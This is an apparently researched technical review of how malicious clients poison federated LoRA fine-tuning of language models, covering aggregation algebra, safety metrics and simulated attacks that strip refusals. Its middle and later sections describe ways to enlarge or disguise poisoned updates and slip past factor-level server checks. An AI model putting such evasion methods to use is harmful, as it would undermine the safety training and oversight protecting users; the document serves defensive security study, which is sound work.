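# Malicious-client poisoning of federated fine-tuning for large language models

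## Federated fine-tuning and what a malicious client can do

Federated fine-tuning lets several parties adapt one language model together while each keeps its training data to itself. A server holds the shared model. The parties, called clients, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the changes, which the server averages to produce the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the underlying method, federated learning, at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, where the useful data (photos, typed messages, even passwords) is too private to copy to a data center. With large language models, the clients may be phones or whole institutions, and they rarely train a model from scratch. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Federated Large Language Models*, that most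 clients lack the hardware for this, so research concentrates on fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset.

Organizations want federated fine-tuning because the data that would improve a model for medicine or law mostly sits with separate holders, and privacy concerns or regulation keep them from pooling it. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that collecting good instruction and safety data in one place is expensive as well as legally awkward. Federated fine-tuning protects privacy only partially. McMahan and colleagues argue that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less, but they also show that for a simple model that counts words, the nonzero entries of the update reveal exactly which words a user typed.

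The reasons for using federated fine-tuning are clearer than the extent of its use. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) cites several toolkits with industrial backing, including FATE-LLM and NVIDIA FLARE. The existence of toolkits doesn't show that the method has been deployed, however, and Jiang and colleagues describe the feasibility work they survey as academic. Almost all the evidence on attacks comes from simulations in which one research group controls the server, the honest clients and the malicious ones, usually with public datasets. These experiments can show what a malicious client could do under stated settings, but not how often anyone has tried it.

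### One round of training

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Safety alignment, as used here, adds pairs in which the instruction is harmful and the response declines or steers away. Ye and colleagues call an ordinary pair "normal", a harmful request with a harmless answer "aligned", and a harmful request with a harmful answer "unaligned". The proportion of aligned pairs can be small. In the federated experiments of *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), each client holds 500 instruction samples, 15 (3%) of which are safety examples.

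Training then runs in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each picked client trains that model for a few steps on its own data.
3. Each uploads the result.
4. The server averages the uploads and starts the next round from the average.

The standard averaging rule is FedAvg, from McMahan and colleagues. If $S_t$ is the set of clients picked in round $t$, $n_k$ the number of training examples client $k$ has, and $\theta_k^{t}$ the parameters client $k$ sends back, the new shared parameters are

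$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, \theta_k^{t}.$$

A client with twice the data has twice the weight in the aggregate. Since the server cannot inspect the data, it has to rely largely on the example count $n_k$ that each client reports.

Later experiments borrow from Ye and colleagues' setup, in which ten clients, three of them malicious, hold 500 examples each. Training lasts 100 rounds, and in each round the server draws three clients, who take 10 training steps apiece. Because the datasets are equal in size, each upload counts for a third of that round's average. If the draw is uniform, about 29% of rounds include no malicious client, 52% include one, and 18% include two or three. Malicious clients are therefore the majority in 18% of rounds, even though most clients in the federation are honest. This is a problem for robust aggregation rules, which the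 server uses to limit the effect of a minority of bad updates.

### What the clients send: LoRA adapters

Sending a whole language model back and forth every round would swamp most connections, so clients usually train and send a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the guess that the change a model needs when it adapts to a task is simple even if the model is not. They freeze each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and add a product of two thin matrices to it:

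$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

$W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training updates only $A$ and $B$. $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero, so their product starts at zero and the model is initially unchanged. The constant $\alpha/r$ scales the product.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% of the original. In general, the total is the rank times the sum of the input and output sizes (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). Ye and colleagues use rank 32, which doubles the total. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds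 of attention matrix.

The upload in step 3 therefore consists of a pair of matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each adapted weight matrix. The server receives $A$ and $B$ separately, but the model's behavior depends on their product $BA$. Ramesh and Dass (2025) note in *FLORIST* that the common method FedIT averages the $A$s and the $B$s separately, which does not give the average of the products.

### What the server sees and what a malicious client controls

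The server has the clients' adapters, their dataset sizes, and whatever it can measure by running the models. The training instructions and responses stay with the clients, so nobody checks whether a client's 500 examples are customer questions or instructions for making poison. McMahan and colleagues recognized that a deployed system would have to handle clients that send corrupted updates, but they left the problem outside the scope of their paper.

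Privacy protections can further limit what the server sees. FedAvg does not require the server to know which client sent which update, and McMahan and colleagues suggest sending updates through a mix network or a trusted third party to remove identifying information. They also discuss secure multiparty computation, a family of techniques for computing on hidden inputs. But a defense that scores each client over several rounds needs separate adapters, each linked to the client that sent it. Federations that adopt the strongest privacy protections would therefore lose some of the information that detectors use.

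A malicious client controls its data, its training procedure and its upload. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups attackers on fine-tuning by their access: some can only slip bad samples into the training data, some can edit model weights directly, some publish a poisoned adapter and wait for downloads, and some can only use a company's fine-tuning interface. A malicious client has a mixture of these powers. It receives the shared model in each round for which the server selects it, so it can inspect the weights and test whether its earlier poison survived. It does not have to persuade anyone to install its adapter, because the server merges it automatically. Its main handicap is that the server averages its update with those of other clients, which dilutes the poison. In the ordinary threat model, it controls neither the server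 nor any honest client.

A malicious client can poison either its data or its model update. In data poisoning, the client trains as instructed but on bad data, then uploads the resulting update. In model poisoning, it alters the parameters, for example by enlarging the update before sending it or by training with an added objective that keeps the update close to those of honest clients. Ye and colleagues study only data poisoning, while *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* tests both, with malicious shares from 1% to 20%. Data poisoning takes little skill. Ye and colleagues get their attack data either by keeping the samples that annotators flagged as unsafe in public safety datasets or by prompting an off-the-shelf model to write harmful instructions and answer them. Model poisoning is harder to carry out but gives the attacker more ways to evade a check, so testing a defense only against data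 poisoning is an easier test.

Attackers' aims differ as well, and each calls for its own measurement.

Removing refusal is the attack aim with the most direct evidence. Ye and colleagues define it as making the shared model respond harmfully to harmful instructions and normally to normal ones. Their base model is the pretrained Llama2-7B rather than the chat version, which Meta had already trained to refuse. The refusals in their experiment therefore probably come largely from the honest clients' data, and the attack works partly by keeping the model from learning them. Removing refusals from a model already trained to refuse is a related but different test.

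Another aim is to plant behavior that appears only under certain conditions. Li, Liu and colleagues use the word *backdoor* only for a learned link between a trigger in the input and an output the attacker chose, where the model otherwise behaves normally. Published triggers range from single odd tokens to long templates, themes and cues in another language. Topic-specific behavior is similar but needs no secret phrase. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, malicious clients train on refusals about one chosen topic until the shared model declines to discuss it, so anyone who asks about the topic sees the effect.

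A malicious client's crudest aim is to make the model worse overall. Jiang and colleagues list slower training, training that never converges, and worse answers across the board among the possible effects of attacks on federated models. This aim is also the hardest to hide, because the server can detect the damage with any ordinary quality test.

### How researchers measure the damage

The federated experiments repeatedly use four scores. Three measure safety from the model's answers to AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests.

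The keyword rule ("Rule" in the tables) searches each answer for stock refusal phrases, and the safety rate is the share of answers that contain one. MD-Judge is a language model that reads a request together with its answer and decides whether the answer is safe. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) built it by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, as described in *SALAD-Bench*. The reward-model score ("RM") comes from a model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. It is an average, not a percentage, and is often negative; higher is better. The experiments measure helpfulness on the first turn of each conversation ("MT-1") in MT-Bench, a set of general tasks that a strong language model grades.

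Attack success rate (ASR) is defined differently for different attacks. In *SALAD-Bench*, it is one minus the safety rate. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and it means little without the same rate on inputs that lack the trigger.

The four recurring scores are listed below, before and after an attack in which 30% of clients are malicious. In both studies, the honest clients train on LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the malicious clients train on the unsafe part of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

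| Shared model | Rule (%) | MD-Judge (%) | RM | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, no malicious clients (Ye and colleagues) | 82.88 | 66.15 | −1.72 | 4.19 |
| Llama2-7B, 30% malicious (Ye and colleagues) | 49.81 | 25.96 | −2.97 | 4.14 |
| Llama3.1-8B, no malicious clients (Tao and colleagues) | 90.77 | 75.77 | −1.55 | 2.72 |
| Llama3.1-8B, 30% malicious (Tao and colleagues) | 51.73 | 14.81 | −3.97 | 3.18 |

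All three safety scores fall, while the helpfulness score, MT-1, barely changes or even rises, so a server that monitored only MT-1 would not detect the attack. The size of the fall depends heavily on how safety is judged. The attacked Llama3.1-8B responds safely to about half the requests according to the keyword rule, but to about one in seven according to MD-Judge.

Keyword matching looks for stock refusal phrases, while MD-Judge assesses whether the answer is harmful. An answer that apologizes and then supplies the instructions passes the keyword rule but fails MD-Judge, and a harmless, rambling answer with no stock phrase fails the keyword rule but passes MD-Judge. Li, Dong and colleagues compared both methods with reference labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful answers a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On their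 basic test set, keyword matching scored 0.058 and MD-Judge 0.818. These figures come from MD-Judge's developers, and part of its training data came from some of the same collections as the tests. On HarmBench, a benchmark outside that training data, MD-Judge's accuracy was 83.72%, close to GPT-4's 84.46%.

The keyword rule's error varies, even in direction. In the table, the rule rates every model as safer than MD-Judge does. *PandaGuard* (2025) tested jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), and its keyword judge erred the other way, reporting consistently higher attack success than the language-model judges. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.071 and 0.126. The order can also reverse within one experiment. After one of the repairs Ye and colleagues tried, the shared model scored 77.31 on Rule and 84.23 on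 MD-Judge.

MD-Judge is the better of the two instruments, but language-model judges also make mistakes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed the style of the answers in a dataset and saw the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rise by as much as 0.24. This matters here because fine-tuning on a malicious client's data may well change a model's style as well as its willingness to answer harmful requests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports large disagreements between two popular judges across 25 models and 10 attacks, so at least one of them must also disagree with people. The worst result is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges, not including MD-Judge, with 6,642 human labels and found that on jailbreak outputs they did only slightly better than chance on average. Its sample contained only answers that another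 automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result applies to contested cases and would understate the judges' accuracy on a model that plainly refuses or plainly complies.

How well LLM judges detect harm also depends on the subject. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges recognize explicit harms such as violence fairly well but do poorly on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Much of the data that cannot be pooled comes from regulated fields, so a federation of banks, for example, would be relying on judges for a subject they handle poorly.

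None of the three safety scores penalizes a model for refusing too much. A model that declined every request would get a perfect keyword score, and an attack that makes the model refuse requests on one topic can leave the safety rate unchanged or improve it. Helpfulness scores would show this only if the test included that topic.

Comparisons between papers are less reliable still. Tao and colleagues graded MT-1 with GPT-5-mini, which did not exist when Ye and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, so the 4.19 and the 2.72 in the table are not on the same scale. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a safety rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points, before counting any variation between training runs. A gap of two or three points between defenses in a single run could therefore easily be chance.

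## Analysis: how adapter averaging sets one client's influence

How far one client can move the shared model in a single round depends first on how the server averages adapters. A LoRA adapter affects the model only through the product of its two factors, so a server can average adapters in several ways, and the same malicious upload can have quite different effects under each.

### Averaging the factors is not averaging the products

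Let $p_i$ be client $i$'s share of the round's training examples, so that the shares sum to one. Client $i$ changes a weight matrix by $B_iA_i$, and FedAvg applied to those changes would give $\sum_i p_i B_iA_i$. FedIT computes the averages $\bar B = \sum_i p_i B_i$ and $\bar A = \sum_i p_i A_i$ and installs $\bar B\bar A$. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *FLoRA*, multiply this out for two clients:

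$$\bar B\bar A = p_1^2B_1A_1 + p_2^2B_2A_2 + p_1p_2\,(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1).$$

Each client's own product now carries its weight squared. The bracket holds the cross terms, which pair one client's $B$ with the other's $A$, a combination that neither client trained. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) gives the form for any number of clients:

$$\bar B\bar A = \sum_i p_i^2\,B_iA_i + \sum_{i\neq j} p_ip_j\,B_iA_j.$$

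Ten clients of equal size produce ten own products and ninety cross terms, each with weight 0.01, so the cross terms account for 90% of the total weight. In Ye and colleagues' three-client rounds, they account for two-thirds.

Wang and colleagues call the cross terms noise and argue that with more clients they become much larger than the real update. Counting them overstates the error, though. If every client uploaded the same factors, each cross term would equal the right answer and FedIT would make no mistake at all. Rearranging the sums gives the exact discrepancy:

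$$\sum_i p_iB_iA_i - \bar B\bar A = \sum_i p_i\,(B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A).$$

The right-hand side is a covariance between the clients' $B$s and their $A$s. It is zero when all clients hold the same $A$ or all hold the same $B$, and it can grow large when clients differ in both.

In practice all the clients in a round start from the same factors $A$ and $B$ and train for a few steps. Suppose client $i$ ends with $A + a_i$ and $B + b_i$, and write $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the weighted averages of the changes. Then FedIT moves the product by

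$$B\bar a + \bar bA + \bar b\,\bar a,$$

while averaging the products moves it by

$$B\bar a + \bar bA + \sum_i p_i b_ia_i.$$

The two rules differ only in the last term, which contains the changes to both factors and is small when those changes are small. The squared weight in the expansion is therefore a misleading measure of influence. A client making a modest change has roughly its ordinary weight $p_i$ under either rule. The rules differ noticeably when a client uploads large changes to both factors, which a malicious client may well do.

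Averaging can also introduce errors when all clients are honest. *FedRot-LoRA* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-number example in which the correct product is 1. One client reaches it with $B = 2$ and $A = 0.5$, and another with $B = 1.5$ and $A = 2/3$, but FedIT averages the factors separately and gets 1.75 × 0.583, or about 1.02. That error is small, but if one client held $(1, 1)$ and the other $(-1, -1)$, two correct answers would average to zero. With larger matrices, rotations play the role of flipped signs, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they cause much of FedIT's error. *AFLoRA* (Zhou, Pang and Wang, 2025) found that averaging the factors before multiplying them gave lower accuracy than multiplying first.

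Some researchers consider cross terms useful. *Sefora* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues, 2026) cites the HetLoRA paper's argument, supported by experiments, that computing each client's product first loses information about how clients relate to one another.

### One malicious client among ten

In a simplified example, every matrix is a single number. Nine honest clients upload $A = B = 1$, one malicious client uploads $A = B = 5$, and all ten hold equal amounts of data. If all ten were honest, every averaging scheme would give 1.

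Under FedIT both averages are 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the installed product is 1.4² = 1.96. Of this, 0.81 comes from products of honest clients' factors, 0.90 from cross terms between honest and malicious factors, and 0.25 from the malicious client's own product. If the tenth client were honest, the last two terms would be 0.18 and 0.01. The malicious client therefore raises the installed product by 0.96, and three-quarters of that increase (0.72) comes from the cross terms.

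Averaging the products gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4. This mathematically correct average moves two and a half times as far from the honest value of 1 as FedIT's does, because it includes the malicious product at its full weight of one-tenth. If the server instead fixes $A = 1$ for everyone, the malicious client can enlarge only $B$, and the result is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4.

Suppose the malicious client has share $p$ and multiplies each factor it controls by $s$. FedIT then gives $(1-p+ps)^2$, averaging the products gives $1-p+ps^2$, and freezing $A$ gives $1-p+ps$. At $s = 100$ and $p = 0.1$, these are about 119, 1,001 and 10.9.

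The ranking assumes that the size of each factor is fixed. With $A$ frozen, a client could still reach 3.4 by sending $B = 25$. Freezing $A$ stops a client from enlarging both factors, but it doesn't limit $B$, so any effective limit has to come from the server. The example also leaves out direction, apart from the sign of a single number. Direction matters because a harmful update to a language model may be ordinary in size.

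### What a client can still change under the other schemes

Federated learning researchers proposed the alternatives to FedIT to improve accuracy or reduce overhead. According to *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026), the field compares them on average accuracy and communication volume, and the papers proposing them tend to report that their own method performs best. No published study appears to compare them under attack. The closest is *Lorica* (2025), which considers malicious clients sending arbitrary updates in a frozen-$A$ scheme, but it concerns adversarial training, which aims to make a model withstand doctored inputs. The security claims below are therefore inferred from the algebra, and an experiment could overturn them.

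**FFA-LoRA** keeps $A$ at its random starting value $A_0$ and trains only $B$, so clients send half as much. Its shared update is $\bar B A_0$ (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*), which equals the average of the products because every client has the same $A_0$. The adapter is less expressive, however. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA*, found that FFA-LoRA performed worse than plain factor averaging when few parameters were being trained.

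Each row of $A_0$ picks out one direction in the layer's input, so at rank 32 in a layer 4,096 numbers wide, the update can respond to only 32 directions. A malicious client cannot choose those directions, but its $B$ contributes, with weight $p_i$, to how the layer responds to each of them. Honest clients teach the model useful behavior through the same 32 directions, so there is little reason to expect them to be too few for harmful behavior. Fixing $A_0$ does help the server inspect uploads. The server already knows $A_0$ and can ignore any other $A$ that a client sends. Comparing two clients' $B$s is also almost the same as comparing their products $BA_0$, because long random rows are nearly orthogonal.

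**RoLoRA**, the method of Chen, Guo and colleagues, trains the factors in turn. In one round, all clients hold $A$ fixed and train $B$, and in the next they hold the new $B$ fixed and train $A$. (They write the product as $AB$, which makes no difference here.) Each round's average is exact because all clients share the fixed factor. "Robust" in the paper's title refers to handling more clients and fewer trained parameters, not to resisting attacks.

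In any single round, a malicious client is as limited as under FFA-LoRA, and the scalar example gives 1.4. Across two rounds it is less limited, because a client selected in both kinds of round can influence both which input patterns the adapter responds to and how it responds. If the honest clients made no correction, two rounds would give 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, which is FedIT's result one round later. The honest clients would correct somewhat, because each trains against the factor it has just received, but experiments are needed to measure how much of the poison this undoes.

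**FLoRA** stacks the factors instead of averaging them. The server sets the clients' $B$s side by side and their weighted $A$s one above another, and the product of the two stacks is exactly $\sum_i p_iB_iA_i$. The weight $p_i$ goes on only one factor because putting it on both would square it. Clients can use different ranks. The download grows with the number of clients. For example, ten adapters of rank 16 make a stack of rank 160. Each client then merges the stack into its copy of the base model and starts the next round with a fresh adapter.

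In FLoRA, a malicious client's block goes into the stack unchanged. Its factors never mix with honest ones, so the cross terms disappear, along with any partial cancellation they might have caused, and the scalar result is 3.4. FLoRA also accepts different ranks, so a malicious client can contribute more directions than the others unless the server sets a maximum. Because the server broadcasts the stack, every client receives every other client's individual factors, though the FLoRA paper does not present this as a security matter. A malicious client could study those factors to make its own updates resemble honest ones. Merging also makes cleanup harder, because the poison becomes part of the base weights on each client and can be removed later only if the server has kept the old stacks or an earlier version of the model.

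**FlexLoRA** computes every product, averages them, and reduces the average to a small rank with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of separate directions ordered by strength. The server keeps the strongest directions and turns them into new factors. For a layer of $d$ by $k$ weights, the decomposition takes on the order of $d^2k$ steps, according to Xia and colleagues, which is a lot of computation for a large model. Ramesh and Dass get the same singular values with far less computation by decomposing the stacked factors and then one small matrix.

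*RBLA+* (2026) treats averaging and extracting a smaller adapter as separate steps, and the extraction has its own security consequences. Suppose the server keeps only the strongest direction in the average. Nine honest clients each send a product of size 1 in the same direction, and one malicious client sends a product of size 25 at a right angle to it. After averaging, the strengths are 0.9 and 2.5, so the extraction keeps the malicious direction and discards everything the honest clients contributed. If the server had first scaled each product down to a size of at most 1, the strengths would have been 0.9 and 0.1, and the extraction would have discarded the malicious direction instead. But the extraction would also discard the contribution of an honest client whose data differed from everyone else's, and including such clients may be the reason for federating.

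*Beyond Factor Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2026) proposes GLoRA, which instead reduces each client's update to the set of output directions it uses, regardless of strength, and keeps the directions that the clients, weighted by data share, most consistently support. In the example above, the honest direction would win by 0.9 to 0.1 without any scaling. Chen, Liu and Zhu designed GLoRA to handle heterogeneous clients, not attackers, and they prove that it reproduces the ordinary average of the products once the server keeps enough directions. A server that sets a high rank to be fair to unusual clients would therefore lose this accidental protection.

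**FedSA-LoRA**, from Guo and colleagues, shares $A$ and keeps each client's $B$ local, so client $i$ ends up with $B_i\bar A$. They argue that $A$ learns general knowledge and $B$ learns client-specific knowledge. They support this with a proof for a simple linear model and a test in which three clients fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. In the test, the $A$s were more similar across clients than the $B$s, and the $B$s diverged further as the data became more heterogeneous.

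A malicious client can thus disturb which input patterns everyone's adapter picks up, but it cannot set what another client's model does with them. In the scalar example, an honest client with $B = 1$ would have a product of 1.4, and it keeps retraining its $B$ on its own data. Planting a specific behavior looks harder here than under the other schemes, but an attacker can still make the models worse in general. The drawback is that the clients have no single shared model. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gap between local and global accuracy for methods that aggregate only one matrix. The server also never sees a $B$, so it cannot compute anyone's product, and each client would have to test its own model for safety.

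| Scheme | What one round installs | Scalar example | Can the server compute each client's product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT | $\bar B\bar A$ | 1.96 | Yes, but cross terms show only in the merged product |
| FFA-LoRA | $\bar BA_0$ | 1.4 | Yes |
| RoLoRA | $\bar BA$ in one round, $B\bar A$ in the next | 1.4 per round | Yes |
| FLoRA | $\sum_i p_iB_iA_i$ | 3.4 | Yes |
| FlexLoRA | $\sum_i p_iB_iA_i$, cut to a smaller rank | 3.4 | Yes |
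| FedSA-LoRA | $B_i\bar A$ on client $i$ | 1.4 for an honest client | No |

The last column assumes that the server receives each upload separately. A federation that hides individual uploads can still inspect the merged result.

This kind of algebra also leaves out how training behaves. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on poisoned data in non-federated training. LoRA did worse against poisoning meant to lower accuracy and much better against backdoors. Counting weights would not have predicted which attack LoRA would handle better.

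### Why the server should check the product

A server looking for bad uploads could measure each factor, for instance by checking that no client's $A$ or $B$ is unusually large. This limits the size of $BA$, which is never more than the product of the factors' sizes, but not its direction. If neither factor's size exceeds 5, the size of $BA$ cannot exceed 25.

In an adapter of rank 2, each row of $A$ detects a pattern in the layer's input, and the matching column of $B$ is the response the layer adds. Swapping the two rows of $A$ without changing $B$ leaves $A$ with the same norm, singular values and set of rows, but each pattern now triggers the other's response. If the two patterns are orthogonal, and so are the two responses, the new product $BA$ is orthogonal to the old one. An adapter's effect depends on how its factors pair up, which measurements of each factor alone cannot detect.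 *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (January 2026) demonstrated an attack that exploits this gap, Gradient Assembly Poisoning, against distributed LoRA systems that never directly verify the product.

Factor checks can err in the other direction as well. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(BQ)(Q^{-1}A) = BA,$$

so a single update has infinitely many pairs of factors, and two honest clients can upload very different-looking matrices that do exactly the same thing. *Align Before Aggregation* (2026) proves the special case in which $Q$ is a rotation. Chen, Liu and Zhu conclude that raw factors are the wrong objects to average in the first place: a server that averages them can install different models in response to identical updates. The scalar example bears them out. The malicious client's product of 25 could arrive as 5 × 5, as 25 × 1 or as (−5) × (−5), and FedIT's result would be 1.96, 3.4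 or 0.16. Averaging the products gives 3.4 every time.

For honest clients, the ambiguity is milder than the formula suggests because they all begin a round from the same factors and take only a few steps. Their matrices stay in roughly the same coordinates, so differences between them carry information. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025), for example, found that poisoned clients stood out in $A$, while $B$ was volatile for all clients. But this depends on clients keeping to the common start. Tao and colleagues, whose detector reads adapter updates, concede that their initialization requirement may be difficult to guarantee in real federations. Some remedies for drift also depend on clients' cooperation. In Zhang and colleagues' method, each client aligns its own factors by rotating them before uploading, and in *AFLoRA*, a penalty in the client's own training objective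 keeps the columns of $B$ near a standard length. A malicious client can skip either step, so the server should do the alignment and measurement itself.

Checking the product need not be expensive. Forming it for a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights at rank 32 takes about 537 million multiplications per client, which adds up over many layers and clients. But the usual comparisons need only small matrices. The overlap between two clients' products is

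$$\langle B_iA_i,\,B_jA_j\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\!\big[(B_i^\top B_j)(A_jA_i^\top)\big],$$

where both brackets are 32 × 32. Computing them takes about 8.4 million multiplications, one sixty-fourth as many. With $i = j$ the formula gives a product's size squared, and three such overlaps give the distance between a client's product and the shared one it started from. None of these numbers depends on which factor pair the client chose to send, so an honest client does not look suspicious merely because its coordinates differ.

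Under FedIT, checking each client's product is still not enough, because the installed model contains cross terms that appear in no client's own product. The server also has to apply the same test to $\bar B\bar A$ before sending it out. Under FlexLoRA, the server has to test the matrix left after truncation, because truncation can change which directions remain. The server could avoid the cross terms by averaging products instead, but a large malicious product has more weight under that rule, so the server would also need to limit the size of each product.

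The server can limit a product's size with a single threshold, but to test its direction it needs some idea of what direction an honest client's product would take, and honest products point in different directions when clients' data differ. A client with unusual medical records and a client training on harmful answers may both look like outliers. Comparing matrices also doesn't show how the model will behave, since a product of ordinary size that is close to its neighbors might still weaken refusals.

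## Simulated attacks that remove refusal

Researchers test whether malicious updates weaken a model's refusals by training a shared model in a small federation that includes some malicious clients, then sending it harmful requests. Ye and colleagues did this in 2024 with a pretrained model. Later that year, *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, by Li, Ngai and colleagues, used chat models, which their developers had already trained to refuse. Tao and colleagues repeated Ye's setup in 2026 on newer models and varied the malicious share. All three studies test only data poisoning, with malicious clients that train on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

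### Keeping a pretrained model from learning to refuse

Ye and colleagues' ten-client federation used two honest datasets of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat and WildChat. The two malicious datasets were the unsafe part of BeaverTails and a synthetic set called MaliciousGen, for which Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote both the harmful requests and the answers. The table compares Llama2-7B's scores with three malicious clients to its scores when all ten clients were honest.

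| Honest data | Malicious data | Rule (%) | MD-Judge (%) | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | none | 82.88 | 66.15 | 4.19 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.81 | 25.96 | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 43.27 | 11.35 | 4.19 |
| WildChat | none | 79.04 | 43.27 | 4.75 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.65 | 12.31 | 4.54 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 30.58 | 5.78 | 4.40 |

According to the abstract, the attack can "reduce safety rate by 70%". This makes sense only as a proportion of the clean score, not as percentage points, because the largest fall in the table is 54.8 points, from 66.15 to 11.35 on MD-Judge. With WildChat and BeaverTails, for example, the MD-Judge score drops from 43.27 to 12.31, a loss of 72%. The largest proportional loss is 87%, with WildChat and MaliciousGen.

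The synthetic data did more damage than BeaverTails in every pairing. Ye and colleagues also generated attack data with two other models, Zephyr and Wizard, and MD-Judge scores fell sharply with both, though slightly less than with Mistral. An attacker therefore does not need a public dataset of harmful answers or one particular model to write them.

Their first version, from June 2024, covered only Llama2-7B, which they listed as a limitation. The version published at ICLR 2025 adds Mistral-7B, whose keyword score falls from 89.81 to 45.77 under the BeaverTails attack, while MT-1 falls slightly, from 5.26 to 5.15. Both versions also test larger federations. With 30% of clients malicious, MD-Judge falls from 55.96 to 11.35 with 50 clients and from 54.62 to 9.42 with 100, so the attack does not depend on having only ten clients.

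The 2025 version also varies the share of malicious clients, using WildChat and BeaverTails and reporting only the keyword score. The score is 79.04 with no malicious clients, 54.81 when one client in ten is malicious, and 36.15, 38.65 and 34.04 at shares of 20%, 30% and 40%. The small rise between 20% and 30% is within sampling error. The 10% result is more striking because the score fell by 24 points even though three of the ten clients are drawn each round, so the malicious client takes part in only 30% of rounds on average.

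### Removing refusals from chat models

Li, Ngai and colleagues started from four models that already refuse harmful requests: the chat version of Llama2-7B, and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-Mini. Before any fine-tuning, fewer than 4% of the models' answers to harmful requests were harmful. The requests came from two similar public lists, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. An OpenAI model judged the answers, though the researchers call this judge only approximate.

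All 15 clients in their federation take part in every round. Honest clients train on medical exam questions (MedQA) or worked mathematics problems (MetaMathQA), and malicious clients train on the unsafe part of BeaverTails. Local training is much more aggressive than in Ye's setup, with 50 steps per round instead of 10 and a learning rate of 0.001 instead of a starting rate of 0.00005.

They compared three ways of fine-tuning a small part of a model:

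- LoRA trains the factor pairs described earlier, about 0.5% to 0.8% of the parameters.
- (IA)³ learns vectors that scale a layer's internal signals up or down, and trains less than 0.01%.
- LayerNorm tuning adjusts only the scaling numbers in the model's normalization layers, at most 0.004%.

(The percentages for Llama-3.2-3B are doubtful. Its row in the parameter table is identical to that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model.)

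With one or five malicious clients, LoRA's attack success rate passed 70% by round 20 in most cases. The other two methods typically ended between 40% and 60%. The abstract gives a peak of 80%, but in one table Phi-3.5 with LoRA, medical data and three malicious clients reached 83.5% on AdvBench and 86.0% on JailbreakBench, up from 1.3% on each before training.

(IA)³ and LayerNorm tuning can do little more than turn existing signals up or down, yet both undid a good part of the developers' safety training. This fits the idea that the chat model can still answer harmful requests and that safety training mostly suppresses this ability, although the experiment didn't test this directly. Li, Ngai and colleagues describe a trade-off in which LoRA learns the target task best but is also the most vulnerable. A simpler reading is that LoRA learns whatever the clients teach it better than the other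 two methods, which had inconsistent effects on medical accuracy even without malicious clients.

The honest clients' data also affected the result. With the same model, the same three malicious clients and ordinary averaging, AdvBench attack success was 83.5% when the honest clients trained on medicine but 49.5% when they trained on mathematics. Li, Ngai and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it means that a success rate measured in one field is weak evidence about a federation in another.

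In another experiment, nine honest clients trained on MedQA, and three malicious clients joined them for only the first few rounds. Attack success rose to as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench within five rounds. The rates stayed roughly the same through about five more rounds of honest training after the malicious clients left. MedQA's medical exam questions contain no refusals, so the honest clients had no data that would reteach the model to refuse. A malicious client that joins briefly, or that the server catches and expels, can therefore leave damage that continued fine-tuning does not repair.

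### How the damage grows with the malicious share

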